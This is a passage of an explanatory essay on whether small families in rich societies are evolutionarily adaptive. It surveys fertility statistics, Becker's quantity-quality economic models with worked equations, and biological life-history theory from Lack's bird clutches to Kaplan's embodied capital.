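# Is low fertility adaptive? Quantity-quality tradeoffs, life-history theory and the long-run success of small families

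## Why small families in rich societies look like a failure of evolved drives

Most animals that find more food raise more young. People in industrial societies have grown far richer over the last two centuries, yet the number of children per woman has fallen, in most rich countries to fewer than two. Biologists call a behaviour *adaptive* if it helps an individual pass on genes. Evolutionary anthropologists and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over whether small families can be adaptive, because people in rich societies could feed and house more children than they have.

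*Fertility* here means the number of children a person actually has. Biologists use *fecundity* for the physical capacity to have them. Fertility collapsed in the rich countries even though fecundity did not.

### How low fertility has fallen

Demographers usually measure fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate for women of that age in a given year. South Korea's rate was 0.8 in 2025, a slight recovery, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025* reports that Japan's rate fell for the tenth year in a row, to 1.14. Germany's was 1.32, the lowest since 1997, according to the Statistisches Bundesamt's *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*.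 The United States reached a record low of 1.57, according to the Washington Examiner's *US fertility rate hits record low*.

These numbers can be compared with the replacement level, the number of births per woman that keeps a population the same size without migration. At that level, each woman has, on average, one daughter who lives to childbearing age. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so this takes slightly more than two births per woman, and the deaths of some girls before adulthood raise the figure to about 2.1 in rich countries. At South Korea's current rate, 100 people, half of them women, would have 40 children, and those 40 would have about 16.

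Global fertility is close to replacement level. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put it at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that it has probably dropped below replacement already, two decades earlier than in the UN's central projection. They put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, higher than in rich countries because more children die in poor ones. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the two economists separated a common world trend from country-specific ones in data for 236 countries since 1950. Of the country-specific trends, 219 point downward and none has levelled off.

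The same analysis complicates the usual story that wealth brings fertility down. The steepest falls are now in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less-educated women. Tokyo has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City or Bogotá (Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*). Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that neither income nor housing costs, childcare, women's education or urbanisation accounts for the pattern. They conjecture that modern life itself makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third (Fernández-Villaverde 2026, *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*). This changes little for the evolutionary question, because people in Bogotá, though poorer than people in Tokyo, eat better and lose far fewer children than nearly all of their ancestors did, and they too could raise more children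 than they have.

Total fertility rates also drop when women postpone births, even if the same women later have as many children as their mothers had. The average South Korean woman giving birth in 2025 was 33.8 years old. The relevant measure for evolution is completed family size, so Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, compare women by year of birth. They still find that completed families have shrunk and more women remain childless. Birthrates in the United States and Europe have been below replacement since the mid-1970s (Goldin, 2025, *The Downside of Fertility*), long enough for the children of the first low-fertility parents to have small families of their own.

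### What natural selection leads biologists to expect

*Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility* (Sear 2015) lists three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ in some trait, offspring must inherit the trait, and the differences must affect how many surviving offspring individuals leave. When all three hold, traits that raise reproduction become more common. *Fitness* is the long-run genetic representation of a person, or of a gene variant, relative to others in the population. *Inclusive genetic fitness* also counts a person's effects on the reproduction of genetic relatives, so an aunt gains some by helping to raise her nieces. Researchers cannot observe the long run directly, so they use counts of surviving children, grandchildren or later descendants as proxies.

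Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016) stress in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* that selection acts on relative fitness, which depends on differences within a population. If every family in a country halved its size at once, relative fitness would stay the same, and the halving itself would cause no selection. A national average of 1.3 children per woman is therefore not, on its own, evidence about fitness. It is harder to explain why a couple with the means to raise five children has two when other couples in the same population have more.

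The expectation that people will use their means to have children comes from *life-history theory*, the branch of evolutionary biology that explains how organisms divide time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Energy that goes into one cannot go into another, and selection favours the division that leaves the most descendants, which is rarely the one with the most births. Among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, mothers carried small children and foraged food over long distances, so a mother who had babies faster might have ended up with fewer living children. An early model tested whether the long gaps between !Kung births struck the best balance between carrying children and carrying food.

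Because resources loosen such limits, life-history theory predicts that people with more resources will have more children. *Understanding variation in human fertility* (Sear, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) describes a substantial body of work showing that wealthier men and women in high-fertility societies do. It also reports how high human fertility can go. Married women among the Hutterites, a North American religious community, averaged almost 11 children each in the early twentieth century. In a comparison of 140 populations, the 70 that did not deliberately limit births averaged 6.1 children per woman, and the 70 that did averaged 2.6.

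The *demographic transition*, the historical shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones, lies between those two averages. Demographers usually describe it with a four-stage model, which doesn't explain why the shift happened. At first both rates are high and the population is small and stable. Then better sanitation and health care reduce deaths while births stay high, and the population grows fast. In the third stage births fall too, and in the fourth the two rates meet again at a low level.

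Evolutionary biologists can easily explain the second stage, where better conditions yield more surviving children, but the third is harder. Part of the fall in births is easy to understand, since parents who expect all their children to live need fewer births to reach a given family size. Three births with no deaths leave as many survivors as six births when half the children die. But selection favours more survivors rather than a fixed number, and in the rich countries the number of survivors fell as well.

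### Vining's challenge

In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) called the conflict between the two the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. The field's "fundamental postulate", he wrote, is that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. But in the evidence he reviewed from modern urban societies, people with more wealth, more success and higher measured aptitudes had fewer children.

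Vining knew that people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, an unusual period of rising fertility, were an exception. Among them, the better-endowed did have more children. Sociobiologists had cited these cohorts most often in support of their postulate. In the cohorts before and after, the better-endowed had fewer children, and Vining concluded that the sociobiologists had generalised from an anomaly.

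This is stronger evidence than a falling national average because it compares people within one population, and selection acts on differences between them. But censuses and surveys often counted children by mother or by household, and some did not separate biological children from stepchildren and adopted ones. They measured men's reproduction poorly, and evolutionary theory predicts that success makes the largest difference among men. The postulate also covers only the next generation, whereas fitness depends on later generations too. A person with few children could in principle have many great-grandchildren.

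Taken at face value, Vining's finding suggests that human drives have stopped working, if they are judged by their effect on fitness. Natural selection kept the desires that led people's ancestors to leave more descendants, such as those for sex, food, standing in the group and the company of small children. Fitness was the *outer objective*, a term from AI safety for the quantity an optimizing process selects for, and some writers in that field cite the human case as a warning about the systems that companies now train. People desired these other things rather than fitness itself. While food was scarce and contraception poor, people who pursued them also had children. People with plenty now pursue the same things and use their resources for homes, careers, travel and the comfort of one or two children.

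Small families can look like a failure of evolved drives even if people never wanted fitness as such. Stulp and colleagues agree with most of their field that organisms have no general-purpose mechanism for maximizing fitness. People respond to cues in their surroundings, and they do not and could not plan five generations ahead. Sear observes that most people with free access to contraception still have children, even though children do rather badly at making their parents healthier, richer or happier. She sees no explanation for this other than evolved mechanisms that lead people to have children.

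Sear and colleagues report that women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having. Goldin attributes part of the decline in fertility to a conflict between men and women. In her account, some women with careers expect their partners to leave the housework and childcare to them, so they put off having children, often for too long. These obstacles weaken the view that rich people simply choose other pleasures over children. They are weaker evidence against a failure of evolved drives, because if desires tracked fitness closely, a career or a quarrel over housework would hardly delay a first birth into the late thirties.

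### Three explanations of one couple

Lena and Jonas, a hypothetical couple, are both 38 and live in Hamburg with two children, two salaries and a three-bedroom flat. They are healthy and could feed and clothe five children, but they have decided to stop at two. Three different claims could explain their decision, and writers on low fertility often treat them as one.

The *economic claim* is that parents have fewer children to invest more in each. Lena and Jonas reckon that with a third child they would need a larger flat, lose a year or more of one salary, and have less time and money for the two they have. They would rather pay for tutoring and university for two children than spread the same sum over three. Because resources are limited, having more offspring leaves less for each, which is called the *quantity-quality tradeoff*. Gary Becker's model of the family is the standard version.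 Kearney and Levine have added social norms and a wider choice of leisure to it, so Lena and Jonas may also stop at two because parenthood has a smaller place in the life they want.

The economic claim is not about fitness. Economists use *child quality* to mean the schooling, health and earnings that parental investment produces, while biologists use it to mean a child's chance of surviving and reproducing. If Lena's daughter becomes a surgeon and has no children, the investment has succeeded by the economists' standard but not by the biologists'.

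The *mismatch claim*, which some authors call adaptive lag, is that drives which once raised fitness lower it in modern conditions. Lena and Jonas want sex, respect and safety for their children, much as their ancestors did. For most of human history, sex led to births whether or not a couple wanted a large family, but contraception now prevents this. Respect used to bring allies and food, which helped more children survive. In Hamburg it comes from degrees and promotions, which people pursue in the same years they could be having babies. Sear mentions a hypothesis of this kind, that evolved inclinations to gather wealth and status become maladaptive where a large family gets in the way of both. Lena and Jonas follow their inclinations and leave fewer descendants than they could have.

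Many evolutionary psychologists have taken mismatch for granted, and some dismissed the study of modern fertility as "counting babies". Stulp and colleagues object that this leaves the claim untested. Modern cities differ greatly from the environments in which humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, but that difference alone does not show that a behaviour is maladaptive. Researchers have to count descendants to find out, because if the new conditions do not reduce their number, there is by definition no mismatch in fitness.

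The economic and mismatch claims can both be true of the same couple. Lena and Jonas may stop at two for the sake of their children's schooling, and that concern may be an evolved drive that now leaves them with fewer descendants. Biologists would call the first explanation *proximate* because it is about how the behaviour comes about. An *ultimate* explanation is about how the behaviour serves fitness, or once did. Evidence that smaller families produce better-educated children therefore supports the economic claim but doesn't show whether small families increase fitness.

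The *lineage claim* is that having fewer children now yields more descendants over several generations, or a lower risk of the line dying out. It is the only claim that implies Lena and Jonas do not lose fitness. On this view, their two children will start adult life with good health, a degree and an inheritance, and will raise more children than they could have if they had grown up in a family of five children. The lineage claim is the main *adaptive reading*, which is any interpretation on which low fertility still serves fitness. It has a sound premise. As Stulp and colleagues note, high fertility in one generation may reduce fitness later, so the number of a person's children can be a poor guide to the long run.

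Even so, the advantage would have to be large or last for many generations. Suppose the neighbours have four children, who have 1.5 children each on average. The neighbours then have six grandchildren, and Lena and Jonas match them only if their two children have three each. If their descendants instead had only 10 per cent more children per head than the neighbours' descendants in every generation, catching up would take eight further generations, or more than two hundred years. In either case, the degree and the inheritance would have to lead to more births, but in the societies Vining reviewed, people with such advantages usually had fewer children than everyone else.

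## The economists' account: parents choose fewer children to spend more on each

A quarter of a century before Vining, economists were puzzling over why the rich had small families. In their theory of consumer choice, people who grow richer buy more of nearly everything. The exceptions, called inferior goods, usually have a better substitute. People stop taking the bus, for example, once they can afford a car. Doepke (2014) points out in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children* that children have no such substitute. Many observers concluded that the rich simply wanted children less, and most economists left the subject to other fields.

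### Children as durable goods

In *An Economic Analysis of Fertility*, Gary Becker (1960) took tastes as given and sought to explain fertility through incomes and prices. He treated children as consumer durables, costly goods that yield satisfaction over many years. Parents decide how many children to have and how much to spend on each, for example on separate bedrooms, music lessons and private colleges. Becker called more expensive children "higher quality" children, as a Cadillac is a higher-quality car than a Chevrolet, but said he did not mean morally better.

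Becker's comparison with cars led him to expect that richer parents would spend much more on each child and also have slightly more children. By the estimates he cited, a household with 10 per cent more income spent about 20 per cent more on cars but owned only 3 per cent more of them, so most of the extra money went on better cars.

Most of the data showed that richer couples had fewer children. Becker attributed this to contraception, which the upper classes had learned about first. In a 1941 survey of Indianapolis, the poorest couples had the most children overall, but among couples who had planned the number and spacing of all their births, the richest had more than twice as many as the poorest.

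That explanation has not held up well, because the pattern persisted after knowledge of contraception spread. Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), in *Fertility Theories*, report census figures for American women born between 1826 and 1960. In every cohort, women whose husbands had better-paid occupations had fewer children. Typically, 10 per cent more income went with about 3 per cent fewer children, and the figure was still 2 per cent for women born in the late 1950s, who grew up with the pill. The link was weak but still negative among the mothers of the baby boom, so Vining's exception for those years may depend on how one measures success.

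### Why number and quality compete

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, found a better explanation in the family's budget. Let n be the number of children, q the quality of each child, and c everything else the parents consume. Quality here is the economists' kind, which parents buy with spending on schooling, health and comfort. Parents maximize a utility function, which ranks the possible combinations by how much satisfaction they give:

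U(n, q, c)

They can choose any combination that fits the budget

pnq + c = I

where I is income, p is the price of one unit of quality for one child, and a unit of other consumption costs 1. The product nq appears because parents pay for quality once per child.

At the best choice, one more euro brings the same satisfaction wherever the parents spend it. Call that satisfaction λ, and write MU for marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of something. Then

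MU(n) = λ × pq

MU(q) = λ × pn

MU(c) = λ × 1

Economists call pq and pn *shadow prices*, meaning the cost to a particular family of one more unit, as opposed to a market price. Another child costs pq, so children are more expensive for parents who choose high quality. Another unit of quality for every child costs pn, so quality is more expensive in a large family. If a couple spends €5,000 a year on each of three children, a fourth would cost €5,000 a year, and spending €1,000 more on every child would cost €3,000. If they spent €10,000 on each, the fourth would cost €10,000.

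Now suppose the couple's income doubles. *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility* (Lam 2003) notes that they cannot double both number and quality, because that would cost four times as much. Suppose also that, at unchanged shadow prices, they would spend the extra money on quality and other consumption and keep the same number of children. As q rises, so does pq, which makes another child more expensive relative to everything else, so they choose to have fewer. With fewer children, pn falls, so quality becomes cheaper and they buy more of it, which raises pq again. This feedback can turn a modest initial shift towards quality into a much smaller family.

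This can happen even if the couple is as interested in children as before. Becker and Lewis separate the "true" effect of income, at fixed shadow prices, from the "observed" effect, which includes the change in those prices. The true effect on the number of children can be positive while the observed effect is negative, provided that income raises the demand for quality much more strongly than the demand for number. With this argument, Becker and Lewis also corrected Becker's earlier paper, in which he had insisted that a child costs rich and poor parents the same.

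Becker and Lewis thought it plausible that income has a much stronger effect on the demand for quality than for quantity, but they gave no reason for it. Becker and Tomes offered one in *Child Endowments and the Quantity and Quality of Children* (1976). Part of a child's quality costs the parents nothing, because it comes from inherited ability, public schools or luck. If this *endowment* makes up half of a child's quality, parents who want 10 per cent more quality have to raise their own spending by 20 per cent. The endowment is a large share for poor parents, so as they grow richer their spending per child climbs steeply and they have fewer children. As the share shrinks at higher incomes, spending per child climbs less steeply and the number of children can rise again. Becker and Tomes could therefore explain why fertility often fell with income and then rose among the richest, without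 assuming that richer parents care more about quality.

### A worked example

In a simple version of the model, close to one that Jones and colleagues solve, the parents would earn w if they spent all their time at work. Each child takes a tenth of that time, and so costs 0.1w in lost pay, plus q in spending. The parents maximize

0.4 ln n + b ln q + 0.6 ln c

subject to

n(q + 0.1w) + c = w

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further unit add less satisfaction than the last, and b is the weight the parents put on quality. Setting each marginal utility equal to λ times the shadow price, and then multiplying by the quantity, gives three conditions:

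0.4 = λn(q + 0.1w)

b = λnq

0.6 = λc

The first and third add up to 1 = λw, since spending on children and on other things together uses up the whole of w. Parents therefore keep 0.6w for themselves and devote 0.4w to their children. Of the children's share, bw goes on quality, which leaves (0.4 − b)w to cover the time. At 0.1w per child, the number of children is

n = (0.4 − b) / 0.1 = 4 − 10b

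| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 3 | 2 |
| Spending per child | 0.033w | 0.1w |
| Spending on all children | 0.1w | 0.2w |
| Pay lost to childcare | 0.3w | 0.2w |
| Parents' own consumption | 0.6w | 0.6w |

When the weight parents place on quality doubles, fertility falls from three children to two and spending per child triples. For parents who could earn €100,000 a year, spending per child rises from about €3,300 to €10,000. Their own consumption stays the same, so all the resources freed by not having a third child go to the other two.

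Income does not affect the number of children in this model, because w has dropped out of the formula for n. A couple on twice the pay can afford more children, but each hour with a child also costs them twice as much, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly. Jones and colleagues conclude that adding a choice of quality is not enough to make richer parents have fewer children. The result depends on the model's other assumptions. If every child also needs €5,000 a year of food and space, then with b at 0.1 a couple on €50,000 has 1.5 children and a couple on €100,000 has two. If instead every child has a free endowment of quality worth €1,000 a year, the poorer couple has 3.75 children and the richer couple has 3.3.

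Causation may also run the other way. Jones and colleagues describe a model in which people differ in how much they want children. Those who want many expect to spend less time at work, so they invest less in their skills and earn less. The model produces the negative link between income and fertility under fairly general assumptions, as long as raising children takes time. If the model is right, part of the pattern in Vining's puzzle comes from people who grew rich because they did not want large families.

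### The cost of time and the return to schooling

Economists use two changes above all to explain why fertility fell over time. One is the rising cost of parents' time, especially mothers'. In a model by Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, the mother does all the childcare and the number of children is proportional to

1 + (husband's wage / wife's wage)

A rise in the husband's wage brings in money without making childcare more expensive, so the couple has more children. A rise in the wife's wage also brings in money, but it raises the cost of her time by enough that the couple has fewer children. In the United States, women's full-time pay rose from less than half of men's to about 80 per cent over roughly a century. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the ratio of the couple's combined wages to the wife's wage from 3 to 2.25, which in this simple model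 means a quarter fewer children. But American women born in the late 1860s had 4.5 children on average, and those born in the late 1950s had 1.8, a drop of 60 per cent. The narrower pay gap therefore accounts for less than half of the drop in this model.

The other change is in the return to schooling, meaning how much a given investment in education raises a child's skills and earnings. In the worked example, b can also reflect this return. If the return doubles, parents behave as though the weight on quality had doubled, even if they care about their children exactly as their own parents did. The return to schooling can also explain why fertility falls as whole countries grow richer. Doepke and colleagues note that teachers' wages rise along with everyone else's, so schooling gets no cheaper relative to pay. In their model, general wage growth therefore changes neither education nor fertility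 unless the return to schooling also rises.

Lam tried to tell the two apart with household surveys from Brazil in 1984 and from black South Africans in the late 1990s. In both, working women with eight years of schooling earned about three times as much as those with none. They also had over three fewer births in Brazil and about 0.75 fewer in South Africa. If higher pay had reduced births by drawing women out of the home, more of the better-schooled women should have had jobs, but the share was slightly above 30 per cent at both levels of schooling. The better-schooled women's children did stay in school longer. In Brazil, 15-year-olds whose mothers had twelve years of schooling were about four grades ahead of those whose mothers had none.

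Lam concludes that investment in children mattered more than the cost of time. These are comparisons between different women, and those with more schooling also tend to differ in many other ways. Adjusting for region and for the husband's schooling and income weakened the link between schooling and fertility, but a substantial link remained.

### Growth theory and the demographic transition

Lower child mortality cannot account for the fall in the number of surviving children. *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* (Hannusch and Yum, 2026) sets out a basic model in which lower mortality leaves that number unchanged.

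The economists Oded Galor and David Weil explained the fall in fertility as economies grew by both the wages parents give up to raise children and the return to schooling. In their 1996 model, machines replace physical strength, in which men have the advantage, so women's pay rises relative to men's. More women then take jobs and have fewer children. Slower population growth leaves more machinery per worker, which raises women's relative pay further.

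Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model covers several centuries, including the long period before industrialization when living standards hardly rose. Thomas Malthus's 1798 explanation for that stagnation was that when people grew richer they had more children, and the larger population had to share the same land. Galor and Weil added education. As technology advances faster, schooling becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each, and better-educated workers then speed up technological progress further.

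A simplified growth model in Hannusch and Yum's survey shows why population surges first and fertility falls only later. Parents must first cover a subsistence level of consumption, s. Fertility is then proportional to (1 − s/w), where w is the wage, multiplied by a term that shrinks as the return to schooling rises. If wages go from 1.5 to 3 times subsistence, (1 − s/w) doubles from one third to two thirds, and fertility can rise steeply. If they go from 10 to 20 times subsistence, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. At that point higher wages barely raise fertility, and any further increase in the return to schooling lowers it.

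Later models extend the idea well beyond Britain. In one by Galor and Omer Moav, natural selection changes how much parents value quality. In another, by Delventhal, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, new production methods and medicine spread outward from Britain, reaching closer countries sooner. Hannusch and Yum report that this model reproduces the timing of fertility decline across countries and the faster pace of later transitions, but they also list cases that fit badly. In France and the United States, fertility began to fall before sustained economic growth began, and in several sub-Saharan African countries it has fallen without a sustained rise in incomes. Technology and schooling may be enough to cause a transition, but they cannot have started every one.

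### What recent models keep and drop

In rich countries, the patterns that the early models were built to explain have changed. Among thirteen of these countries, the richer ones had lower fertility in 1980 but slightly higher fertility by 2000, according to Doepke and colleagues. Across a somewhat larger group, the correlation between women's employment and fertility rose from about −0.5 in 1980 to about 0.75 a decade later. In the United States, the most educated women no longer have the fewest children, except among Black women. In South Korea, richer families have more children than poorer ones, according to Hannusch and Yum.

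Doepke and colleagues accept that the quantity-quality tradeoff describes poorer countries and the past, but argue that it no longer explains the main differences in fertility in rich countries. In the nineteenth century, children at school were not earning, so parents had to choose between schooling and a larger family. Child labour has since disappeared from rich countries, and the state pays for most schools. Studies of twin births there have often found no evidence that an extra sibling reduces education. The demands on a mother's time also limit family size less than they did, because fathers, nurseries and nannies now do some of the childcare.

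People in the newer models still maximize satisfaction within a budget, but many of these models drop the assumption that a couple decides as one person. In a model by Doepke and Fabian Kindermann, either partner can veto a birth. A woman who expects to do most of the childcare may refuse a child that would benefit the couple as a whole, because her partner cannot commit in advance to compensating her. Other models focus on how compatible jobs are with raising children. In one model of Spain, abolishing the long midday break that splits the working day raises fertility by about 6 per cent.

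Kim and colleagues, whose work on South Korea Hannusch and Yum summarize, add competition to the theory by assuming that parents compare their children with other people's. In the worked example, suppose b is 0.1 and parents value only the amount by which their child's quality exceeds half the average. When all families behave alike, this has the same effect as doubling b. Every couple has two children instead of three and spends three times as much on each, but no child gets ahead of any other. Kim and colleagues find that taxing such spending and returning the money as support for families could leave parents better off.

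These additions make the theory more realistic, but also harder to refute. Even in Hannusch and Yum's simplest models, fertility falls as wages rise if a constant is added to consumption in the utility function, but rises if a constant is subtracted. Lam remarks that if Italy's fertility rate were 6, the economic model could explain that just as easily, by a strong demand for children. He thinks the model rules out only a fall in both the number and the quality of children in response to higher income or more schooling. The theory's consistency with low fertility is therefore weak evidence for it.

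### Satisfaction and fitness

Parents in these models maximize their own satisfaction, which comes from children but also from comfort, leisure and pride in a daughter's degree. The couple in the worked example who go from three children to two are doing as well as they can by their own standards, and the calculation does not include how many grandchildren they will have.

In a passage of *A Treatise on the Family* that Lam quotes, Becker suggested that a couple with fewer births could be better represented in the next generation if the extra investment made each child much more likely to survive and reproduce. This is a version of the lineage claim, and the economic model does not imply it. Lam doubts that it holds in modern societies. If well-off parents gain descendants by having few children and investing heavily in them, their children, who are at least as well off, face the same choice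 and should also have few. The lineage would gain only if some later generation had very large families, and the theory does not explain why one would.

The economic model that comes closest to fitness is the dynastic one of Becker and Robert Barro. In Becker and Barro (1986), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, parents care about their children's own satisfaction. The children care about their children in the same way, so the first parents end up giving weight to every later generation. Becker and Barro (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, put such families into a whole economy, where their choices help to determine wages, interest rates and population growth. In its simplest form, the founding parents maximize the sum, over all generations t, of

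α^t × N^(1−ε) × v(c)

Here N is the number of descendants alive in generation t, and v(c) is the satisfaction each gets from consuming c. The factor α is less than 1, so distant generations count for less. The exponent contains ε, a number between 0 and 1, so each additional descendant also counts for less than the one before.

The number of descendants matters in this sum, but parents will accept fewer if each is better off. Suppose N enters as its square root and v(c) is c to the power 0.4. Four grandchildren who consume 25 units each are worth 2 × 3.6, or about 7.2, while nine who consume 5 units each are worth 3 × 1.9, or about 5.7. The founders therefore prefer the four, even though selection favours the nine if all the grandchildren survive and reproduce at the same rate.

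The original dynastic model also reproduces the historical fall in fertility poorly. Jones and Schoonbroodt (2007), in *Complements versus Substitutes and Trends in Fertility Choice in Dynastic Models*, trace the problem to an implicit assumption that the number and the welfare of children are complements, so that parents who expect their children to live better want more of them. The model produces the decline only if the two are substitutes, so that parents are content to have fewer descendants when each lives better. Parents in this version are, if anything, further from maximizing descendants than parents in the original.

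## The anthropologists' account: life-history theory and embodied capital

Biologists described a quantity-quality tradeoff before Becker did. In their version, parents maximize surviving offspring instead of satisfaction. Evolutionary anthropologists later combined the two approaches into a theory of why people in rich societies have so few children.

### Lack's clutches

The biological work began with research on how many eggs birds lay. The ornithologist David Lack expected birds to lay the clutch from which the most young would survive to leave the nest. Where chicks depend on their parents for food, he thought the main limit was how much the parents could bring. Many biologists in the 1940s thought instead that birds laid the number that suited the species as a whole, enough to replace the dead but not so many that the population ran out of food. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991),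 in *Clutch Size*, credit Lack with seeing that selection on individuals would normally outweigh selection on whole populations. A bird that laid fewer eggs than it could raise, for the good of the species, would leave fewer young than its neighbours, and the habit would die out.

Researchers can test this because many birds will raise chicks added to their nests. They move newly hatched chicks from some nests to others and leave a third group of nests alone for comparison. If Lack was right, the untouched broods should produce the most surviving young.

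Most of the experiments that Godfray and colleagues reviewed found that the usual clutch was either the most productive size or slightly smaller. Vander Werf (1992), in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, pooled 42 experiments with enlarged broods and found that parents with extra chicks fledged more young than parents with a normal brood, so birds could, on average, raise more chicks than the number of eggs they had laid.

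This does not necessarily mean that birds lay too few eggs. Poorly fed chicks from a crowded nest may survive long enough to leave it but die over the winter, so biologists now prefer to count the young that survive to breed, or even grandchildren. Raising a large brood may also harm the parents later. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were more likely to die before the next one, so they raised fewer young over their lifetimes.

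The kestrels may not be typical. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 estimates from experiments that changed brood size with 20 from birds whose broods were left alone. Extra chicks lowered the parents' chance of surviving the year, but the effect was negligible within the range of clutch sizes normal for the species. Among the undisturbed birds, those with larger clutches survived better. Some birds are in better condition or live in better places, so they can both lay more eggs and live longer.

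People differ in the same way. Couples with large families and healthy children may just have more money, and researchers can't test this by moving babies between households. They can, however, change the number of young in birds' nests. In 62 such studies of 31 species, McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, found that parents gave more care to enlarged broods and less to reduced ones, and responded more strongly to the reductions.

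### How much to invest in each offspring

In 1974 the biologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell approached the tradeoff from the other side and asked how much a parent should invest in each offspring. Suppose a parent has a budget E, for example of food, and invests I in each offspring. It can then have E/I offspring. If s(I) is the chance that an offspring survives when it receives I, the number of survivors is

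E × s(I) / I

The parent leaves the most survivors by choosing the I for which s(I)/I is largest. At that point

s′(I) = s(I) / I

where s′(I) is the extra chance of survival from a little more investment. Below the best I, each further unit adds more survival than the average unit does, so parents gain by investing more in each offspring. Above it, the same food would do more good in an additional one.

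For a worked example, let an offspring that receives one unit or less always die, and above that let

s(I) = 1 − e^−(I−1)

so that survival rises steeply at first and then levels off. The condition for the best I becomes e^(I−1) = 1 + I, which holds at about 2.15. With a budget of 12, the parent has 5.6 offspring on average, and 3.8 survive.

| Investment in each | Offspring | Chance of survival | Survivors |
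|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 2.15 | 5.6 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |

Each offspring would be more likely to survive if its parent invested 4 units in it, but the parent would then have fewer surviving offspring. Selection therefore favours parents who accept the loss of nearly a third of their young. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, point out that this is far from the economic view, because evolutionary theory predicts that parents will readily sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, if continued reproduction raises their fitness.

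The best I does not depend on the budget E, so a parent with twice as much food should invest the same 2.15 units in each offspring and have twice as many, 11.2 instead of 5.6. Parents who grow richer may spend the extra money on quality in Becker's model, but in Smith and Fretwell's they should have more offspring unless the survival curve changes.

The curve changes if an offspring needs two units before it has any chance of surviving. The best I then rises to about 3.5, and a parent with a budget of 12 has only 3.4 offspring, of whom 2.7 survive. Having so few is adaptive in this case, because a parent who had more would end up with fewer survivors. This argument is hard to apply to Lena and Jonas's small family, because almost every child in Hamburg reaches adulthood, whether it has one sibling or four. If investment in their two children raises fitness, it must do so through something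 other than survival.

### Embodied capital

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan built his theory around such a second effect, that of parental investment on what children can produce as adults. He and his colleagues call the source of this productive ability *embodied capital*. *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster, 2003) defines it physically as body tissue, such as muscle and brain, and functionally as strength, immune defence, skill and knowledge. People add to it by growing and learning, and it wears out without maintenance. A girl invests in her own embodied capital when she grows for another year before her first pregnancy. Parents invest in their son's when they feed him while he learns to hunt, and they cannot give the same food to another baby.

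In *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) start the theory from diet. Chimpanzees rely heavily on food that is easy to collect, and they feed themselves from about the age of six. Human foragers live almost entirely on food they must hunt or extract, such as game and buried roots. Their children do not produce as much as they eat until late adolescence or early adulthood, and foragers get the most from the foods that are hardest to obtain only in their mid-thirties.

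Such a long apprenticeship is worthwhile only if people live long enough to use what they have learned. In Kaplan's models, learning and long life therefore evolve together. People who have invested more in skill gain more from staying alive, and skill is more worth acquiring when they are likely to live longer. Among foragers, fathers and grandparents supply much of the food children need while they learn, which allows a mother to have another baby years before the last one can look after itself.

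Parents in this niche also had to judge what to ask of a child. A child who picks fruit brings home food that day, while one who practises hunting brings home very little for years but a great deal later. The better use of a child's time depends on the place and the season. Children of the Ache in Paraguay and the Hadza in Tanzania produce far more food when fruit is ripe, and !Kung parents consciously weigh the dangers of letting children forage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that selection made parents sensitive to how much training will eventually yield and how likely a child is to die before then.

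The mother's physiology largely adjusted the number of children to the investment each one received, so parents did not also need to work out how many to have. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a mother who nurses a sickly baby for longer tends to conceive the next one later. A woman who eats little, works hard or loses weight is also less likely to conceive. If older children need food from their parents for more years, less remains for the mother, and the gap between births grows.

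Under these conditions, the drives Kaplan describes would have increased fitness. As long as all wealth was food, a family that produced as much food as it could over a lifetime also tended to leave the most descendants.

### Survival and income

Kaplan divides parental investment into the part that raises a child's chance of surviving and the part that raises its income as an adult, where a forager's income is the food he or she brings in. Let x be what parents spend on each child's survival and y what they spend on its income. Parents with a total income E can have E/(x + y) children. In a simple version, their long-run number of descendants is proportional to

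E / (x + y) × s(x) × w(y)

Here s(x) is the chance that a child survives, and w(y) is its adult income, which counts because a forager with more food can raise more children. At the best values of x and y,

s′(x) / s(x) = w′(y) / w(y) = 1 / (x + y)

All three terms are proportional changes. Parents who spend 10 units on each child must have about a tenth fewer children to spend one more unit on each. That is worth doing only if the extra unit raises the children's chance of survival, or their adult income, by more than a tenth.

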